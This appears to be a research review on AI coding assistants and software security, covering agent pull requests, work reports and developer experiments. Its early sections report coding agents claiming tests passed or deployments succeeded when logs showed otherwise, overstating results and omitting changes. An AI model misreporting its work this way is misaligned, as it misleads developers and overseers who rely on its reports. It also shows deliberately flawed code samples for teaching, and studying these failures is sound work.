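False statements are easier to study than missing warnings because researchers can compare them with the code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code for 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to public projects. They rated 406, or 1.7%, as highly inconsistent.

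They could not read so many by hand, so they calculated a similarity score, *s*, from three simpler measures:

*s* = 0.3 × *scope* + 0.4 × *files* + 0.3 × *task*

*Scope* measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. *Files* measures whether the pull request changes the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. *Task* measures whether the wording fits the type of work, such as a bug fix. A pull request with a score below 0.61 counts as highly inconsistent.

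If a description promises new tests but the pull request contains no test files, *files* is 0. The total is then at most 0.60, so the formula flags the pull request. A pull request that scores 0 only on *scope* or only on *task* can still total 0.70, which passes.

The formula does not measure what the code does. A pull request titled "Stop customers opening each other's invoices, with tests" could change the invoice code and add a test file that only confirms customers can open their own invoices, while the flaw remains. The pull request would still score well despite its false security claim, because the length, file types and wording all fit.

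Gong and colleagues checked the score against 600 pull requests that two people had labelled by hand. About 74% of the pull requests it flagged really were misleading (precision 0.742), and it flagged about 55% of the misleading ones (recall 0.548). If those rates held for the full set, about 301 of the 406 flagged pull requests would be misleading, out of a true total of about 550, and the real rate would be 2.4%. This correction is rough, because the researchers deliberately spread the 600 across the range of scores, and error rates in such a sample may not match those in the full set. They also counted partial mismatches as consistent when they calculated the 1.7%.

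They then classified by hand 432 pull requests with partial or clear mismatches. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was that the description claimed changes the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only placeholder or generic text. Omitting a change can be as serious as inventing one, because a reviewer who reads about a new page layout may not look for an edit to the login code.

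Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the rest, but much of that 51.7-point gap comes from one agent. GitHub Copilot submitted 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%, a gap of 20 points. Many of Copilot's highly inconsistent pull requests may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer can reject an empty pull request without checking whether its description is true, so the overall gap doesn't show that reviewers catch most false descriptions.

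### False claims about testing and completion

A coding agent's closing report also covers work that leaves no trace in the code, such as running tests. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such reports with automatic logs of what agents had done in real programming sessions. One agent reported "All tests pass," but its log showed that it had searched through the test files and never run them. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no push command.

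More often, the agent has done real work but exaggerates the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed 339 inaccurate or unsupported claims and found that 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent tried to fix a plugin that hung when the main program started. It tested the plugin with a stand-in for the main program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the program would start normally, but it hung again on the user's next attempt. In another case, an agent reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" after a fix, but the health check had been run on the previous version, and the new one had not started.

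In a third case, an agent was supposed to keep certain work sessions out of a list. It wrote a filter, its tests passed, and it reported that the function removed those sessions before displaying the results. But under one condition, the function returned before gathering the information the filter needed, so it removed nothing. An access check with the same fault would let every user through whenever that condition arose, and the developer would have a clear description and passing tests as reasons to trust it.

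Yang and colleagues found these 339 claims by looking for conversations in which a developer challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted the error. This method favours mistakes with visible symptoms, such as a program that hangs. A developer is less likely to challenge a false claim about an access check, because the page works normally for legitimate users.

To estimate how common the problem is, the same researchers compared a separate random sample of 435 reports with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). This figure includes reports with any statement that went beyond the evidence in the record, on any subject. Many of those reports were mostly accurate, and the figure doesn't measure how often reports were deceptive or the work failed.

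Claims of success seem to deserve more suspicion than admissions of failure. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, nine final reports contradicted the record, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A late edit like that could remove a security check after the tests had passed.

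In a June 2026 test, Anthropic gave each of several Claude models a record of programming work that contained obvious failures, such as failing tests or missing features, and asked for a summary. Earlier models failed to disclose the problems more than half the time. Opus 4.8 did best, and Mythos 5 did slightly worse. Anthropic had chosen records in which a model had already misled the user, so the test shows how models behave in situations where they are likely to mislead, not how often they mislead people in ordinary work.

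Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes an automated classifier that searched for training sessions in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.18% of sessions for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher, and the drop between models is more informative than either rate.

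| Source | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | A clear contradiction between the final report and the work, in training | 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 |
| Gong and colleagues | A pull request description that fits the change poorly, by formula | 1.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim in a report from real work | 37% |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Failure to disclose problems, on records chosen as tempting | Over 50% for earlier models |

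The four figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. The 37% figure is the most relevant to a developer deciding whether to trust an agent's report on a real project, because it covers ordinary sessions and includes claims that go further than the evidence. None of the four is specific to security.

A second AI tool that reviews the work can also make false claims about tests. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) built a tool that uses a language model to report whether a pull request contains evidence that someone checked the change. They compared some of its findings with facts that ordinary software had extracted from the same pull requests. Of 77 findings that the author had added no test, 21 (27%) concerned a pull request that contained a test file. Some of these files may have been existing tests that the author had edited, which would make the finding literally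 true but misleading. The model did far better on claims about missing requirements. Of 879 findings that a pull request contained no requirement, only one concerned a pull request with a detectable link to an issue, where requirements usually appear.

VeeReview's overall verdicts were too unreliable to use for individual pull requests. Depending on the question, they matched the agreed human labels between 4% and 60% of the time, below the 80% minimum Dautovi and Wu had set. The two human raters also barely agreed with each other, so the questions may be part of the problem.

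### Why a fluent explanation is weak evidence

The same model writes the code and the explanation, so a gap in one is likely to recur in the other. For example, an assistant could accurately explain that the Java bank client, which skips the name check, opens an encrypted connection, confirms that a trusted authority signed the certificate and then sends the login. A developer could verify each of these statements and become more confident in a program that sends passwords to an attacker. If the explanation falsely stated that the program checks the server's name, the developer could at least look for that check and find it missing.

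A model can still find a flaw on a second attempt that it missed on the first, as the results on detection show. Asking it again to look for a particular problem can therefore provide evidence that its original explanation did not. The explanation's polish is not evidence, because models also write clearly and confidently when they are wrong.

Reports on longer tasks must leave out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents took a median of 59 actions in a session and made four claims about them. On average, the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Many of the missing actions were probably routine, such as opening files, so the proportion alone isn't alarming. But a sparse report was also a weak sign of trouble, because in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

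When an agent kept to its original plan, the sequence of steps in its report tended to resemble the work it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan instead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared only broad types of action, such as reading or editing files, so this doesn't prove that the reports were false, but it gives developers a reason to check the code itself for any planned security step.

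Good presentation may also influence AI reviewers. On the three questions that VeeReview answered using a language model, it rated pull requests from agents 16 to 18 percentage points above those from people. On a fourth question, which it answered by applying a fixed rule to the files alone, the difference was 6 points. Agents linked their pull requests to an issue more than twice as often as people did. After Dautovi and Wu adjusted for these links, the presence of tests and the size of the change, the difference on the fourth question was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the other three shrank but remained. They concluded that the model's judgements partly reflected how contributors had presented their work. VeeReview matched human judgement poorly, so this result is a reason for caution about AI reviewers but not a measurement of their bias.

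There is less evidence on how explanations affect people who judge code. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Ferdowsi and others in which a participant trusted a code comment that described behaviour the program did not have. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies from 2026 by Grunde-McLaughlin and others, who designed a display to help people find errors in an agent's work. The display raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. Neither result concerns explanations of security-relevant code, but both suggest that extra information can reassure people without much improving their judgement.

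Software can do some of the checking of a report against the work. Yang and colleagues built a detector that extracts each claim from an agent's report and looks for support in the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector can check only the claims a report contains, so it would flag nothing in an accurate report on the invoice page that never mentioned who may open an invoice.

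## Whether developers notice insecure code in experiments

If neither the code nor its explanation deals with who may open an invoice, the code will reach customers without that check unless the developer thinks of it. Benchmarks can't show how often developers do, because they test only what a model writes, which a developer may edit, reject or use unchanged. Researchers have therefore given people the same programming tasks with and without an AI assistant and searched the finished code for flaws.

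### Early experiments, mostly with students

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reported the most pessimistic result. It compared 33 people who had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, with 14 who had none. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates. Both groups could search the web and had up to two hours for short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. The table gives the share of answers that were secure, whether or not the code worked.

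| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 22% |
| Open files from one folder only | 9% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 39% | 64% |
| Turn a number into text, in C | 21% | 21% |

Each person in the comparison group accounts for 7 percentage points, so these figures are rough. People with the assistant were more likely to write insecure code on the encryption and database tasks, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on the other three tasks is weaker.

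The folder task shows how a flaw got past someone who was thinking about security. The program had to open files in `/safedir` and refuse all others. One participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then added the restriction to the request. The assistant produced a check that worked like this:

```python
if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
    return None
return open(path)
```

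The participant accepted the function, and a quick test would have supported that decision, because it opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and refuses `/private/keys.txt`. But it also opens `/safedir/../private/keys.txt`, because it checks only how the path begins, and the two dots mean "go up one level". A secure version works out the file's real location before checking it. Most participants who wrote a secure version already knew to do this or found it on the web, and Perry and colleagues suspect that people with an assistant searched the web less.

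Another participant did test the assistant's code for signing messages, but checked only whether the signing worked. The tests passed, and the participant submitted the code, which was insecure.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller difference. The researchers asked 58 students to write 11 functions of a shopping-list program in C, at home, over two weeks. A randomly chosen group used an editor that suggested code from a weaker version of Codex. That group's rate of critical security bugs was at most about 10% higher than the other group's.

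The researchers also traced the assisted group's bugs and found that students had written 63% of them, while 36% were in suggestions the students had accepted. This doesn't show that the students were more error-prone than the model, since the split also depends on how much code each contributed. Dropout may also have affected the comparison, since 47 of the 105 students who signed up never produced code that the researchers could analyse.

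*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2024) reported a possible benefit from using Copilot. Its 25 participants, nearly all students, each solved one C problem with Copilot and another without it, with instructions to write secure code. The researchers listed possible weaknesses and scored each solution by the percentage it avoided. On the easier problem, writing a sign-in function, the median score was 81.8 with or without Copilot. On the harder one, processing a file of transactions, it was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without.

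That gap equals one and a half weaknesses on a list of 12, and it was not statistically significant. On the easier problem, the mean score was slightly lower with Copilot (77.3) than without it (80.9). The experiment is weak evidence that Copilot makes code safer, but it is a reason to test harder problems on more people.

The three experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sandoval et al. and Asare et al. used only C, and Perry et al. also found no clear difference in security on their one C task. Perry et al.'s strongest evidence of harm came from encryption in Python and a database command in JavaScript. In the database task, the assistant often built the command by joining pieces of text, which leaves it open to SQL injection. Many participants did not know JavaScript well, and one explained, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did".

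### Professionals with newer assistants

Mousavi and colleagues tested professionals with a later model in their Copilot experiment, in which every developer missed the server-name check. They hired 44 freelancers with at least a year of Java experience. Each did one task with Copilot running OpenAI's GPT-4o and another without any AI tool, in varying order. The researchers told all of them that their code would be assessed for security as well as function.

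One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account through OAuth, which works in three steps:

1. The program sends the user to Google's sign-in page, where the user agrees to give it access.
2. Google returns a short-lived code to the program.
3. The program exchanges the code for a token, which it then presents whenever it reads the mailbox.

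All 44 participants completed the connection task, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without.

It made little difference to security. No submission in either group was fully secure.

| Flaw | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
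|---|---|---|
| Connection: old or unspecified version of TLS | 19 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Connection: accepts any certificate | 2 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Connection: no check of the server's name | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Gmail: no `state` value | All | All |
| Gmail: no PKCE | All | All |
| Gmail: unencrypted traffic | 2 programs | None |

The `state` value is a random number that the program sends in step 1 and expects to get back in step 2. Without it, an attacker can substitute the response from a different sign-in. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) lets Google confirm in step 3 that the program presenting the code is the one that asked for it, so a stolen code is useless. The programs also kept the application's own secret in the source code or in an unencrypted file.

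Counting only fully secure submissions is a strict standard that can hide partial improvements. Everyone missed the name check, so no connection program could have passed, even if the rest of it was secure. The flaw in the first row, leaving the TLS version unspecified, is dangerous only if the computer's default settings allow an old version. But comparing the flaws individually gives much the same result. The largest difference in the table is two programs, and Copilot had no significant effect on any of the flaws.

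The Gmail result still matters for security because twice as many people with Copilot as without it ended up with a working program, and all the working programs in both groups were insecure. An unfinished program can't expose anyone's mail, but a developer who would have given up or asked a colleague for help may now have an insecure program that looks ready to release.

In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with 159 developers, most of them freelancers. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used Gemini Advanced, a paid version launched in 2024. They wrote parts of a Python web application in which users register, log in and keep a list of links. Everyone was told to pay attention to security. Two researchers then scored the 138 working applications, giving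 a point for each of five common flaws the application avoided.

The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant, because gaps this large would turn up about 8% of the time if the tools had no effect. This result is inconclusive and doesn't show that the tools made no difference. The researchers had calculated that they needed 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect, and they lost 21 participants whose applications did not work.

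The totals also conceal large differences between flaws.

| Share of applications with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Password storage improved most, but almost every application in every group was open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to a site where the visitor is logged in. Only four participants reported doing anything about it, compared with 19 who mentioned SQL injection. Developers seem to have used Gemini to deal with dangers they already had in mind. For instance, one described asking it to choose between hashing methods. But the researchers could not see the conversations,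 so they can't show that better questions produced the better code.

### What happens when somebody asks for security

Few developers in these experiments asked an assistant about security, even when they knew that someone would check the security of their code. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, seven of the 44 developers used security-related words in a prompt, and five of those seven had only copied the words from the task description. Perry and colleagues reported that 4.3% of users mentioned security. That matches two of all 47 participants, but only 33 had an assistant, so the true rate among those 33 was probably 6%.

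Of the two Copilot users who deliberately raised security, one finished the Gmail program and then asked Copilot to review it "from a security perspective". Copilot gave several recommendations, including encrypted storage for credentials, but the developer left the task without changing anything.

The other developer began the connection task by telling Copilot to act as a security expert. The code it produced had all three connection flaws in the table and accepted any certificate. Copilot added a note to replace that part before using the program in production. When the developer asked it to double-check the code, it switched to Java's normal certificate checks. Those checks would have worked from the start, because the researchers had set up every computer to trust the test server's certificate.

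Mousavi and colleagues tested how much such a request would have helped everyone else. They reopened the 38 Copilot conversations that were still available and added "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices" to the end of each. In the connection task, this corrected 13 of the 14 programs with an old or unspecified version of TLS, and the only program that would accept any certificate.

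Copilot was less effective for the name check, adding it in 42% of cases and recommending it in 45% of the rest. In about a third of the programs, it neither fixed the flaw nor mentioned it. On the Gmail task, it advised protecting secrets and tokens but could not undo the developer's decision to store the secret in the program, and it suggested only weak protection for tokens, such as hidden files. It never mentioned the missing `state` value or PKCE.

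A general request therefore helped most with flaws that the model readily associated with good practice. The researchers sent these requests themselves, so the correction rates show what Copilot could do, not what developers would have done with its answers. Developers may not act on those answers, as the person who asked for a review and ignored it shows.

An employer or client can also ask for security when assigning the work. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, tested this with password storage. A website should store each password only as a salted hash, a scrambled version that nobody can reverse directly. The hash function should be deliberately slow, as BCrypt is, so that a thief who steals the database can't try billions of guesses a second.

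The researchers asked 80 freelancers to write the registration step of a website in Java and randomly divided them into four groups of 20. The groups' instructions differed only in whether they included a sentence asking for secure storage and a sentence asking the developer to use an AI tool. Freelancers who weren't asked to use an AI tool could still do so. The researchers scored each program from 0 to 7, with 6 matching the industry standard, and sent back any that left passwords readable.

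| Instructions | Average score at first | Sent back |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence | 1.3 | 15 of 20 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 17 of 20 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 3 of 20 |
| Both sentences | 3.3 | 6 of 20 |

(The paper's text says that the researchers sent back seven programs in the last group, but its list of participants and its overall total of 41 both point to six.)

One sentence about security had a far larger effect than any assistant in these experiments. The instruction to use AI had no clear effect, since neither the drop from 1.3 to 0.3 nor the drop from 4.0 to 3.3 was significant. A late reminder also helped. The researchers sent programs back to 41 people and told them to store the passwords securely, and 35 submitted a new version. The average score rose to 5.2 in the group that had received neither the security sentence nor the instruction to use AI.

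Yardim and colleagues also report that AI tools improved security when developers received instructions about both using AI and security. In that group, the 13 people who used AI averaged 4.6, and the seven who did not averaged 0.9. But those seven had ignored the instruction to use AI, so they may have been inclined to ignore instructions about security too. The group told only about security gives a fairer comparison, because its members could choose whether to use AI. In that group, the 11 people who used AI averaged 4.2, and the nine who did not averaged 3.7.

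The same researchers watched 21 students do a similar task in a laboratory in 2023, and the recordings show several ways in which students failed to use good advice. One student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords, received an answer that mentioned BCrypt, and adopted everything in it except BCrypt. Another received secure code using BCrypt with a salt but could not install the library it needed. The student told ChatGPT that adding libraries was impossible and asked how to hash a password anyway. ChatGPT replied with code that used SHA-256, a fast hash function that needs no extra library, without a salt. The student's submitted program scored 2 out of 7.

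ChatGPT answered that last question correctly. The loss of the salt was easy to miss because the student had asked only for code that would run, and it did. Fourteen of the 21 students said they did not trust AI tools' suggestions about security, yet only two checked every piece of code before using it.

Warnings are a more direct way to get developers to check. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelancers another password storage task. In three of the four conditions, participants used a chatbot that the researchers had altered to recommend MD5, an outdated hash function. The researchers tried prompts to consider security, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and official guidelines on storing passwords. All three improved developers' awareness, but 32% of those who received a warning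 still accepted weak code. They believed it was secure, and many said they were confident in their choice.

This result shows that a warning can fail even when it is correct and specific to the code. To act on the warning, a developer must believe it over the assistant and recognise a better alternative. The researchers made the chatbot give bad advice, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real assistants recommend MD5.

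### Why the results differ

Whether developers were asked for security matters a lot, and the evidence is strong because Yardim and colleagues assigned the instructions at random. But a request helps only to the extent that people know what it involves. Storing passwords securely is a well-known problem with a standard solution, so a one-sentence request led many developers, or their assistants, to use BCrypt. Mousavi and colleagues also told their participants that security counted, but none added the server-name check.

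Task difficulty has a clearer effect on whether people finish than on whether the result is secure. Copilot doubled the number of working Gmail programs but could not raise the success rate on the connection task, because everyone working without it already succeeded. Asare and colleagues suggest that people facing a hard problem settle for any solution that works, while Copilot's suggestions stay about as secure as they are on easier ones. That would explain why Copilot seemed to help on the harder problem. The Gmail task doesn't support this idea, because it was harder than the connection task and Copilot users still left out the same protections as everyone else.

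In the Gemini study, developers who had programmed for longer tended to write more secure code, but the correlation was 0.2, so experience accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores. Security training or work made no significant difference. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 engineers, found that experience did not reliably predict security in the sessions it observed.

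Specific knowledge of security seems to help developers decide which of an assistant's outputs to accept. A developer who recognises a dangerous database command can repair it, however long they have been programming. On the database task set by Perry and colleagues, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their programs, while those with it copied 7%. Across all the tasks, 86% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had written.

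The age of the model probably also explains part of the difference. Codex often wrote database commands that were open to SQL injection, and the people who used it did worse on that task. Gemini users' code had this flaw about half as often as code written without AI. The comparison can't isolate the model's contribution, because the two experiments used different languages, tasks and participants, and none of these studies ran the same experiment with both an old and a new model.

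All the assistants in these comparisons are now out of date, and none of them was a coding agent. A current model might well include the server-name check or PKCE without a reminder. The findings about how developers behave are likely to stay true for longer. Developers asked mainly for working code, and many accepted it once it worked.

### Do assistants make developers overconfident?

Perry and colleagues found that, on every task, people with an AI assistant rated their answers as more secure than people without one did, although the assisted answers were often less secure. The difference remained among people who had written insecure code. On the encryption task, those with the assistant rated their confidence that they had solved it securely at an average of 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.0 for those without it.

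Within the assisted group, people who trusted the assistant less wrote more secure code. On the folder task, those with secure answers rated their trust at 1.3, compared with 3.9 for those with insecure answers. This doesn't prove that distrust makes code safer, because people who understood the problem could see that the assistant's answer was wrong, which would both lower their trust and improve their code.

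Later experiments have not confirmed that assistants cause the overconfidence. After each task, Mousavi and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed that they had solved it securely. None of them had. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Response | Connection, without Copilot | Connection, with Copilot | Gmail, without Copilot | Gmail, with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
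| Agreed | 17 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Neutral | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Disagreed | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Over the two tasks, 31 of 44 answers were wrongly confident without Copilot, and the same number were with it. Copilot users said outright that their code was insecure in three answers, compared with eight without Copilot, but the researchers found no significant effect of Copilot on these ratings. With only 22 people in each condition, they could have missed a moderate effect.

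The larger Gemini study found something similar. Participants rated the security of their applications at 5.23 out of 7 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. These ratings are close together and high for applications that avoided only about two of the five flaws on average. Paying for the tool did not increase trust in it, although one participant reasoned that the paid version "must generate good code, right?"

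Asare and colleagues found that participants without Copilot were less confident than those with it on the harder problem. The participants without Copilot also had lower security scores, so the difference in confidence may have been justified.

In the password study, six freelancers refused to improve their programs after the researchers asked them to store the passwords securely. Several were sure that the passwords were already "encrypted". They had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse in a moment. Four of the six had not used an AI tool.

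Developers overestimate the security of their code with or without an assistant, and only the 2022 experiment gives good evidence that the assistant made this worse. An assistant could still increase the harm without making anyone more confident, by helping more people finish a working program whose security they then overestimate. On the Gmail task, 20 people had a working program with Copilot, compared with ten without it.

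## How checking becomes the developer's job

Researchers examined the code at the end of the experiments, but at work developers mostly decide for themselves what to check and when to stop. Developers have described how they do this in interviews, forum posts and surveys, and a few researchers have watched them do it. The developers' accounts don't always match what the researchers saw.

### Distrust alongside daily use

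*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 27 software professionals and an analysis of 190 Reddit posts and comments. Almost all the interviewees used an assistant very often, most of them daily. Most distrusted the security of its suggestions, but many still used it for security work, such as finding vulnerabilities or anticipating how someone might attack a system.

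They dealt with their distrust by checking the output, typically in three steps:

1. The developer reads the code and looks for anything odd. Almost all the interviewees said they did this.
2. The developer copies the code into the project, runs it and fixes whatever fails.
3. Colleagues review the code before it joins the project, and somebody tests it. About half the interviewees mentioned review by colleagues.

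This routine doesn't always include a security check. Some interviewees looked for security flaws while reading the code, but most cared more about whether it worked, and one didn't check its security at all. A developer could follow all three steps with the invoice page without ever trying another customer's invoice number.

Even short code can be insecure. The Java client that accepts the wrong server is six lines long, yet one interviewee saw no need to worry about security because the assistant wrote only small functions. Another could ask ChatGPT for code in Rust but hardly knew that programming language and would be unable to tell whether the answer was correct. Many interviewees kept their own code out of the assistant for fear of leaking it. An assistant that can't see a project can't fit its code to the project's access controls, so the developer has to do that.

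Few interviewees had encountered an actual security problem caused by an assistant. A security expert found mistakes in most generated snippets, including passwords stored without hashing. A director rarely saw glaring vulnerabilities, perhaps because the two were looking for different things.

These accounts probably overstate how much ordinary developers check. Eight of the 27 interviewees were security experts, and the group rated its own secure-coding skills far above those of developers in earlier samples. Klemmer and colleagues also warn that people may exaggerate how much they check. Security seems to come up less often when no interviewer asks about it. Only two of the 68 Reddit posts dealt specifically with security, and none of the 122 comments did.

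Not everyone reads the code, either. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed researchers who write code for their work and found that 52.8% described checking it by running it and seeing no errors, while 19.4% described reading it. The respondents were not professional developers, and much of their code may never face an attacker.

In *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants*, Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues (2026) searched public discussions of GitHub Copilot for concerns about security, privacy and trust. They found 383 relevant comments from June 2021 to March 2025 on Reddit, Stack Overflow and the technology forum Hacker News. The comments fell into four groups: leaked or poisoned training data, insecure suggestions, unclear licensing, and misplaced trust. The paper describes leaked training data as the most common concern in one passage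 and insecure suggestions as the most prevalent in another, so it is unclear which was more common.

One Reddit user, discussing insecure suggestions, argued that Copilot offers code "because it's common rather than good". A Hacker News user expected beginners to trust it blindly and experts to find little use for it. Another commenter said their employer had banned Copilot after colleagues spent their time fixing its bugs.

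The researchers filtered the Reddit comments with six keywords: "violate", "privacy", "insecure", "leak", "trust" and "security". This shaped the results, because those words closely match the four groups and the filter would have excluded a comment that described a missing access check in other terms. The comments show what people worried about, but not how many developers worry or whether worry changes how they check.

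### Fourteen engineers at work

*From Preventive to Reactive*, which appeared in 2026 at SOUPS, a conference on usable security, sets what engineers said beside what they did. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and AI tools. Then 14 of them did a programming task with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, while an interviewer watched the screen. They chose from three tasks, and one person did all three:

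- Write the part of a web application that lets users update their profiles.
- Set up a new server project with a configuration system and a page that reports whether the server is running.
- Repair a function that sometimes put files in the wrong user's folder when several people uploaded at once.

The instructions never mentioned security, although each task required a decision about it. The engineers had just spent about half an hour discussing security, and most had rated their trust in AI-generated code between 4 and 7 out of 10. Several described vulnerabilities they had caught in an assistant's suggestions.

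The engineers put hardly any of this in their prompts. According to the paper's abstract, findings and discussion, none of the 14 mentioned security in an initial prompt. Another passage in the findings gives the number who didn't as 12, which would mean that two did. The 12 may be a mistake, because it is also the number of engineers who caught no unstated security flaw.

One of the two who did catch a flaw was working on the profile task. The agent's code took the user's identity from the request itself. A Python version of the flaw could look like this:

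```python
def update_profile(request):
    data = request.get_json()
    user = find_user(data["user_id"])
    user.display_name = data["display_name"]
    user.bio = data["bio"]
    user.save()
```

The person sending the request controls everything in `data`. Someone logged in as user 123 can change the number to 124 and rewrite a stranger's profile. The server should instead take the identity from the session, its own record of who has logged in:

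```python
    user = find_user(session["user_id"])
```

The engineer saw at once that any user could update any profile, but the agent had followed its instructions. According to the task description, the request would contain a `user_id` that participants had to handle, so a developer who compared the code with the requirements would have found that they matched. Five other people did this task, and none caught a flaw that the description didn't mention.

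The second engineer, who was repairing the upload function, fixed the mixed-up files and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent raised ways of overloading the service that the engineer admitted not having thought of. So only one of the 14 found an unstated flaw by examining the code, while the second engineer found some by asking the agent.

Years of experience did not predict who would catch a flaw. The first engineer had two years' experience and the second had three, while people with four or five years caught nothing. But nobody had more than five years' experience, so the study can't show how more experienced engineers would do. The researchers also grouped participants by whether they began their careers before, during or after the spread of AI tools, and found no pattern. That grouping is doubtful, because some people listed as starting before 2022 had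 only two or three years' experience.

The researchers conclude that security thinking has moved from writing code to reviewing it. A developer who writes the profile function by hand has to decide where the user's identity comes from. When an agent writes the function, the developer has to notice that it involved a decision. One engineer admitted to overlooking things and no longer reading line by line, and said that "security considerations take a backseat in my head". Another said they used to think through unusual cases more. But a third had become more aware of security because the assistant sometimes suggested protections they hadn't considered.

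These accounts make the shift believable, but the study had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the shift made the code less secure. The experiments found that developers writing by hand also leave out protections. The research setting may also have lowered participants' standards. One engineer was satisfied with the result for research purposes but would not have been "in actual job life".

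### How the engineers coped

Several participants had found their own ways to control an agent, without guidance from their employers. One removed the agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made unwanted changes. Another wrote a configuration file with rules on style and error handling before giving the agent any work. A third insisted on approving each change separately, and often took only an outline from the assistant and wrote nearly all the code by hand. During the session, this engineer was alarmed to realise that the agent could run scripts on the computer.

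Other methods concerned what went into the prompt. One engineer kept templates describing the application's structure and tests. The engineer who caught the profile flaw advised against giving an AI tool client details or security keys.

These methods guard against different things, so the paper's claim that they worked when people used them is too strong for insecure code. The table applies five of them to the profile function.

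| Method | Main protection | Would it expose the profile flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove permission to write files | Unwanted changes | No |
| Set rules on style and error handling | Inconsistent code | No |
| Approve changes one at a time | Changes that slip past unread | Only if the reader knows where the identity should come from |
| Rewrite the code from an outline | Code the developer doesn't understand | Perhaps, because the developer has to choose where the identity comes from |
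| Ask about remaining security concerns | Flaws the model can recognise | Perhaps |

Asking the closing question takes the least effort and knowledge of any method in the table, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI will point out every flaw. When Mousavi and colleagues added a similar request to their participants' conversations, Copilot fixed some flaws and never mentioned others.

Several engineers also thought of the assistant as a junior colleague whose work they should check. One of them described reading the generated code before running it. But they did not consistently ask it for secure code during the sessions, so the comparison may reflect their intentions more than what they usually do.

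### Why generated code is hard to review

An agent can write a thousand lines in minutes, but a person needs much longer to understand them. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort passages from a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, then worked out by hand how practitioners think AI is changing code review. Their findings are hypotheses drawn from opinion. Some of the articles came from companies that sell review tools, and AI may have written others.

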